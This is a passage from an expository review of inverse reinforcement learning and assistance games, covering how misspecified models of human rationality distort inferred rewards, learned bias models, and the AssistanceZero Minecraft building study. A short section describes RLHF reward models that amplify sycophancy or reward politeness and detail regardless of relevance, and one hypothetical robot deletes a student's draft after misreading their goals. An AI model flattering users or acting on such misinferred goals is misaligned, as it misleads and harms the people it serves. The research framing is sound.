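where θ* is the true reward parameter and θ̂ is the robot's maximum-likelihood estimate. The condition, strong log-concavity, is that the log-probability of any action, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount c.

With unlimited data, no value of θ can make the model fit better than a perfect model would, so θ̂ can fit better than θ* by at most D. Because of the curvature, θ* fits worse than θ̂ by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. If D is small, that distance must therefore be small too.

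How much this guarantees depends on c. Let θ be how much more a person values coffee than tea, and suppose the robot assumes β = 1. If θ is 1.1, the model predicts that the person will take coffee 75% of the time. If they actually take it 73% of the time, D is about 0.001 and the robot infers a θ of 1.0, an error of 0.1. For a robot that considers values of θ between −3 and 3, c is 0.045 and the bound limits the error to 0.2. If it considers values between −10 and 10, c falls to 0.000045 and the bound allows an error of 6.5. People with very strong preferences almost never take the drink they like less, so very different values of θ predict nearly the same behaviour.

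The condition can also fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up from the centre is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As θ increases, the log-probability of going up falls and then rises, so it is not concave.

They also derived a bound on D for a short-sighted person, meaning one whose discount factor is lower than the robot assumes:

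D ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. The bound is linear in the mismatch but very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it comes to 500, while the squared error in the grid simulations could not exceed 9 because θ had to lie between 1 and 4.

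The simulations therefore provide better evidence than the formula does that ordinary biases do limited damage. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, underestimated the role of chance, or were still learning the task. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with D.

They also collected demonstrations from ten people, who steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate these people and treated the network as the true human. They then gave the robot a series of human models, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the network. The robot's estimate of the landing pad's position improved as the model got closer to the network. This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number, and the researchers tested only one way of gradually correcting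 the model.

### When a small error becomes large

Hong and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the robot's model of the person can produce a large error in its estimate of θ. When actions are continuous, for any set of observed actions, one can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by as little as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the estimate is more than half the largest possible value.

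The construction makes this person unusually likely to choose exactly the actions in the data. In one example, actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the robot sees the action 1, which suggests a θ near 1. But the person's θ is near 0, and people with such a θ are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose actions very close to 1. The interval of these actions can be so narrow that the bias hardly affects D, even though it completely changes what the observation implies about θ. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the data in advance.

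Skalse and Abate found failures that don't depend on such a coincidence. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured how differently two reward functions rank policies, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. They proved that if the observed behaviour differs even slightly from what the human model predicts, no model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred and true reward functions.

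The proof uses people who are nearly indifferent. At β = 1, someone who values coffee 0.01 more than tea takes coffee 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred ranking, but serving the wrong drink lowers this person's utility by only 0.01. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the proof demonstrates the problem only near reward functions under which nothing the person does matters, and that such reward functions are unlikely.

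The result about discounting is more worrying. If the robot's discount factor differs at all from the person's, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can reach about 0.5, at which point the two have almost nothing in common. To see how this could happen, suppose a person values money they will receive next year at 0.9 of its face value. Lending 900 now and getting 1,000 back in a year is worth exactly 0 to them, but they also find lending a nuisance, equivalent to losing 1, so they usually decline.

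A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 values the loan at 910 − 900 = 10. To explain how often the person declines, it must infer that the nuisance costs them 11. If someone then offers to borrow 1,000 and repay 1,005 the same day, the robot turns down a deal that is worth 4 to the person. With larger sums, a smaller mismatch would do the same damage, so no mismatch is small enough to be safe in every case. Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for a robot that is slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes.

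The two groups reach different conclusions mainly because they allow different reward functions. The bound for short-sighted people grows with R_max, so it is uninformative when rewards can be very large. Skalse and Abate put no limit on rewards. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and do not establish when strong log-concavity holds. But Skalse and Abate concede that some of their negative results may disappear if the robot considers only a restricted set of reward functions that includes the true one.

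Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use a restriction of this kind in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights of limited size. Their robot chooses the environments in which it watches the expert, and knows how each of them works. If the expert departs from the assumed model, for example because the robot has the wrong value for β, the guarantee on the robot's later performance still holds, with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour under that model.

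### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, using the Bradley–Terry rule. This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways people break the rule. They may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Raters may also want different things, and comparisons of pairs cannot reveal which kinds of rater are present. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses in two groups. The raters' log-odds favour the first group on average, but only because they choose its response 98% of the time in one pair; in the other three pairs across the groups, they lean the other way. The fitted reward model gives the first group the lower average score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language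 Human Feedback* (2026) describes a different problem. If the preferred responses in the data tend to be detailed or polite, the model may reward those qualities even where they are irrelevant. As with the snack, more comparisons of the same kind would not correct these errors.

### When bias reveals more than rationality

A robot that knows about a person's bias can sometimes learn more from that person than from a rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) had expected perfectly rational people to be the most informative. In *Human irrationality*, they tested this by changing the equation that a rational planner solves, one part at a time. Their simulated people were short-sighted, optimistic, averse to losses, mistaken about chance, or biased in other ways.

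The comparison used 20 randomly generated tasks, each with 64 possible reward functions. The robot knew exactly which bias the person had and how strong it was. For every bias except the one based on loss aversion, there was at least one strength at which the robot inferred the reward better from the biased person than from a rational one.

In a driving simulation, a driver wanted to merge between two cars, and the robot had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. Identifying the weight with certainty would take ln 4, or about 1.39, nats of information. The robot gained 0.70 nats from a driver who planned three steps ahead, 0.56 from one who planned five, and only 0.004 from one who planned seven. The seven-step driver merged in much the same way whatever the weight, while the other two revealed more about the weight because they left the road to overtake if they cared enough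 about speed.

Bias does not always help. In the snack example, each choice by the impatient person is less than half as informative as one by a patient person with the same β, even if the robot knows about the impatience.

The advantage also disappears if the robot mistakes the bias for noise. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could leave the robot worse off than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond their planning horizon, and the robot concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. A robot with an approximate model of the bias usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise, whether it knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong or assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness.

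The claim that biased people can be more informative is a new formal prediction. It follows from modelling biases in detail, and it contradicted what the researchers expected. They supported it with proofs and simulations but did not test it with human participants. Because they picked the best strength for each bias after seeing the results, their work shows that helpful biases exist but not that people have them. One of the best-performing biases was believing that outcomes are more random than they are, the reverse of the "illusion of control" that the researchers had set out to model.

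Chan and colleagues explain that an experimenter cannot assign people a bias and has no independent record of what they want. An experimenter can solve the second problem by giving participants known goals, as Ho and colleagues did by telling them which colours were safe. Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. A trial could then compare what a robot learns from these people with what it learns from people who plan ahead.

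## Can the model of the person be learned instead of assumed?

In Chan and colleagues' simulations, the robots learned well from biased people because the researchers told them which bias each person had. Nobody can give a robot that information about a real person, so other researchers have tried to have the robot infer some or all of it from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that each attempt must still assume something about how behaviour relates to goals. The assumption may just be in a less obvious place, such as the training data or the starting point of the learning.

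### Choosing from a list of biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who may have false beliefs and discount the future inconsistently. A reward d days away feels as if it were divided by 1 + kd. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person takes $100 today instead. But if both payments come 30 days later, the $100 feels like $3.23 and the $110 feels like $3.44. The person therefore plans to wait for the $110, then changes their mind when the $100 becomes available.

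Only some people foresee this change of mind. In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. Beth has similar tastes but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The researchers' algorithm uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's tastes, beliefs, type of discounting and level of noise together. They gave it data on three trips, in which someone ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A model without inconsistent discounting concluded that they preferred doughnuts.

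The person in this example is fictional, so there was no true preference to check the answer against. Evans and colleagues instead asked 50 people, and 54% (±7 percentage points) chose the café, which is too close to an even split to show that most people agree with the algorithm. A separate experiment gives better evidence that people consider temptation. When 120 participants knew that someone liked the café, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the routes. The researchers wanted a better standard than human judgement for later work.

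People also depart from perfect planning by relying on familiar routines. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a taxi driver who reaches a landmark by first driving to their workplace next door, because they know that route well. A robot that expects only Boltzmann noise may conclude that the driver enjoys the streets near work.

Cundy and Filan simulated such a driver in a grid where entering a square carried a penalty, except for up to five squares. Their algorithm was given the set of possible routines, but not which ones the driver used. After five trips, it assigned the true reward function a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for standard Bayesian IRL.

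The improvement was much smaller with real people. In the online game Wikispeedia, players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The algorithm had to tell a player's target from another article equally far from the current page, so guessing would be right half the time. Adding routines for reaching popular articles raised its accuracy from 62% to 66%. The model fitted best with about 150 routines, but the number of explanations to check can grow exponentially with the number of routines.

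Both projects let the robot learn how a particular person makes mistakes, but only within a list of possibilities that the researchers wrote. Both still use the Boltzmann rule for anything not on the list.

### Learning the whole planner

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases instead of assuming a list of them. They worried that a robot might look for the wrong bias. Suppose a student underestimates how long a paper will take, works late into the night and misses the deadline. A robot that explains everything by impatience might decide that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

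Shah and colleagues' robot represents the planner, which turns a person's rewards into behaviour, as a neural network. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The robot can adjust the network to fit the person's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues added the assumption that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Each of their two algorithms needs one more assumption.

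- The first algorithm needs to know what the person wanted in some of the tasks. It learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then infers the rewards in another 1,000.
- The second algorithm knows none of the rewards but assumes that the person is close to rational. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated rational agent, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person.

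They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around a grid. Six made no random errors. One of these was perfectly rational, and the other five were biased in ways such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The remaining six planned in the same six ways, but with Boltzmann noise added. The table shows how much of the maximum possible reward a robot would collect by planning with the rewards it had inferred. Each of the first two columns is an average over six kinds of people.

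| The robot's model of the person | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learned from a rational starting point | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network fixed as Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network fixed as perfectly rational | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Exact planning algorithm, assumes near-perfect rationality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

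Learning the planner therefore worked better on average than fixing it. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this gain was "dwarfed" by the accuracy lost by planning with a neural network instead of an exact algorithm. Their results support this only for people who act without noise. For noisy people, the exact algorithm's assumption was so wrong that both learned networks did much better.

The second algorithm needed the rational starting point and collected only 3% of the possible reward without it. Yet the version without it was better at predicting what people would do when the walls of the grid moved. For the perfectly rational person, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version with the rational start. This is an extreme case of what Milli and Dragan had found with real teachers, that better predictions need not bring better inferences.

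The second algorithm still assumes rationality, but only as a starting point for learning. The first instead learns from thousands of tasks in which what the person wanted is already known. Researchers can create such tasks by assigning people goals, but what the robot learns from them will help only if people make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own goals. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that biases probably differ between tasks.

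### Mistakes that repeat

The Boltzmann rule treats each mistake as independent of the last. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out that people are more consistent than this. If someone has taken a slow route to work four days in a row, they will probably take it on the fifth, but a robot that knows they want the shortest route and uses the Boltzmann rule will keep predicting the short one.

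Their solution applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of separate actions:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total discounted reward from following policy π. The person in effect draws one policy at random, with better policies more likely, and then sticks to it. Each action the robot sees is evidence about which policy the person drew.

Suppose there are two equally long ways around an obstacle. The ordinary Boltzmann rule gives each a probability of one half, however often the person has gone right. The new model has a consistency setting, which here works like a number of imaginary earlier choices in each direction. Laidlaw and Dragan set it to 0.2 in most experiments. At that value, seeing the person go right once raises the probability of going right again to 1.2/1.4, or 86%, and seeing it a second time raises it to 92%.

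They tested the model on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game about preparing soup together. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model did almost as well as a network trained on recordings of other players, although the new model had less than three minutes of play from each person. Pauses made up most of the recorded actions and caused part of the Boltzmann model's failure. It did better when the researchers left them out, but the other two models still predicted more accurately.

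They also trained assistants to cook alongside each model of a person, and tested them with a simulated partner that imitated recorded players. The assistants trained with the new model did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Letting an assistant remember its partner's earlier actions made little difference, although such memory should be useful if people are consistent. The researchers suggest that assistants with memory may be harder to train.

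In all these tests the robot already knew the reward function, and the model still assumes that people are close to optimal. Skalse and Abate proved that a robot using the Boltzmann rule can identify the best behaviour even when the rule can't explain how the person acts, as long as the person chooses the best actions most often. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore go too far when they argue that a robot using the rule can't infer the correct reward if the rule can't explain behaviour when the reward is known.

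The new model should still make a robot more cautious about inferring preferences from habits. If a perfectly consistent person takes a snack instead of dinner ten evenings in a row, the robot learns nothing more about their preferences after the first evening. Under the ordinary Boltzmann rule, it would count each of the ten choices as separate evidence that they prefer the snack. Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference for later work.

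Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes a smaller change by letting β vary with the situation. This can represent a driver who is careful at junctions and careless on empty roads. However, if β can be any positive number in each situation, a robot that observes one-off choices between two options can learn which one the person prefers, but not by how much.

### A game with 10^400 goals

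In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues used learned human models to train assistants for their Minecraft house-building game. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 positions and ten block types, counting air. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. The game has about 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The house plans used as goals came from an earlier study in which people designed houses, and the researchers held some out for testing.

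No computer could store a separate probability for each plan, so the assistant uses a neural network to estimate which type of block belongs at each position and to predict the person's next action. A search algorithm adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, then uses both predictions to compare possible sequences of actions.

The network learns by playing many games with a simulated person whose plan is available to the training program. The human model controls the simulated person's actions instead of appearing as an explicit factor in Bayes' rule, and the network learns what those actions usually reveal about the plan. If real people act differently, the assistant will draw the wrong conclusions, just as it would with a wrong formula.

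Laidlaw and colleagues first compared learning algorithms using one fixed human model. The best assistant trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method, contributed 7% of the house. AssistanceZero contributed 27% and reduced the simulated person's block placements and removals from 200 to 158.

### Eight models of a builder

To find a realistic human model, the researchers recorded five people building houses in a game over 18 sessions. The builders saw the house plan as a transparent outline in the game, so the researchers knew exactly what each builder was trying to do. In half of the sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the plan.

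They then compared eight models.

- Two models learned only to earn reward and used no recordings. One, trained with PPO and a bonus for randomness, approximates a Boltzmann-rational person. The other, trained with AlphaZero, is closer to perfectly rational.
- Three models imitated the recordings. One used the solo sessions, one used the sessions with a helper, and one used both.
- Three models combined one of these imitators with planning, by a method called piKL. They look ahead for actions that earn reward but favour actions that the imitator considers likely.

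The table compares the two reward-based models with the versions of the other models that used all the recordings. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone, and lower is better. The other columns show how much of the house each model had built.

| | Prediction error | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
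| Near-rational (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation and planning | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

An error of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about one in seven. An error of 12.23 corresponds to about one in 200,000, which is worse than guessing at random among the game's 20,000 or so actions. The imitation model was the best at predicting single actions, but its small mistakes accumulated and it built much too slowly. Adding planning made the predictions slightly worse but brought the speed close to that of real people.

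The mixed models have a setting for how much weight planning gets. With the most planning the researchers tried, the model built 82% of the house in ten minutes, and with the least it built 65%. They chose a value in between that matched people's speed while still predicting their actions well. Like β, this setting controls how effectively the simulated person pursues the goal. The researchers could fit it to people only because they knew the people's goals.

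The planning part also assumes that the assistant will do nothing, so in that respect it models a literal human. Any teaching the simulated person does has to come from the recordings.

### Which models produced the best assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of eight human models, then tested each assistant for 100 games with all eight. The assistants trained with the mixed models did best. They generally increased the share of the house that was finished and reduced the simulated person's work. Those trained with the Boltzmann-rational and near-rational models did worst.

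This supports the claim that a more realistic human model produces a more useful assistant, with two reservations. Six of the eight simulated people were based on the same 18 recordings, so an assistant trained with one of them had an advantage with the others. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers tuned the mixed models against human data but reported only one level of randomness for the Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model built about three times as much as real people in the first three minutes, and more randomness (a lower β) would have slowed it down.

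More noise might not have made it realistic, though. In the Overcooked experiments, Laidlaw and Dragan used as much noise as they could without reducing the simulated cooks' scores to almost nothing. In a long task, independent random errors can ruin a plan well before they resemble the errors people make.

### Help for real builders

The researchers then tested an assistant trained with the mixed model based on all the recordings. Each of 16 participants built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it, in varying order, alone, with this assistant, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate the helper in the recordings. The houses were new to both assistants, and participants did not know which helper they had.

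| Helper | Average helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Assistant trained to imitate a helper | 1.7 |
| Assistant trained in the assistance game | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with the game-trained assistant than when working alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person removed one or two blocks, it removed the other extra blocks.

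These results come from real people, unlike those in most work on assistance games. They show that an assistant trained with a partly learned human model can be useful, but not how much the human model contributed. No participant worked with an assistant trained on a Boltzmann-rational partner, and the assistant that did badly was trained by a different method altogether. The comparison between human models therefore still rests on simulated people.

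The task also avoids the hardest part of the problem, because a house plan fully describes what the builder is supposed to want, and the researchers could display it on the screen. Nobody can specify a person's preferences about their health or career so completely. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose writing a large set of task descriptions, having one model play a user with a given task, and having another judge whether the assistant completed it. The designers would again assign the goals, and the assistant would learn how a simulated user pursues them.

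### Guarantees without a fixed level of rationality

Two theoretical papers from 2026 place the rationality assumption elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues require the person to choose well only in the long run.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the assistant no human model at all, because it can learn from the rewards which responses work. They state their guarantee of about 63% of the best fixed code's reward in terms of regret:

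regret = (1 − 1/e) × (reward from the best fixed code) − (reward the pair earned)

Over T rounds, regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), or about T^(1/2) if the pair agree beforehand how to announce new plans.

The proof splits the regret into two main parts. The first is the difference between the plans the person computes and the best fixed code. The second is what the pair lose while the assistant catches up with a change of plan.

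However, the person must follow a prescribed algorithm without error, which is a stronger assumption than the Boltzmann rule. The assistant must also see the true reward. If it relied on the person's ratings instead, it would again need an assumption about how those ratings relate to what the person wants.

The guarantee also requires the sequence of goals to be fixed before the game starts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how it can fail if goals respond to the players. Suppose a person can press one of two buttons to ask for one of three drinks. The drink wanted least often is the goal in at most a third of the rounds, so a fixed code that gives each of the other two its own button would succeed in at least two thirds. But in any round, each button can give at most one drink a better than even chance of arriving, so at least one of the three has no more than an even chance when the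 person wants it. An opponent who knows both players' strategies can make such a drink the goal in every round, so the pair fall short of the best fixed code by at least one sixth of a point per round on average, however long they play.

With three drinks, this rules out matching the best code's reward, but it doesn't rule out reaching 63% of it. With five drinks and four buttons, the same calculation rules out 63% as well. The argument depends on an opponent who always picks the goal that the pair handle worst. People's tastes may change in response to an assistant in less unhelpful ways, but the theorem gives no guarantee for those cases.
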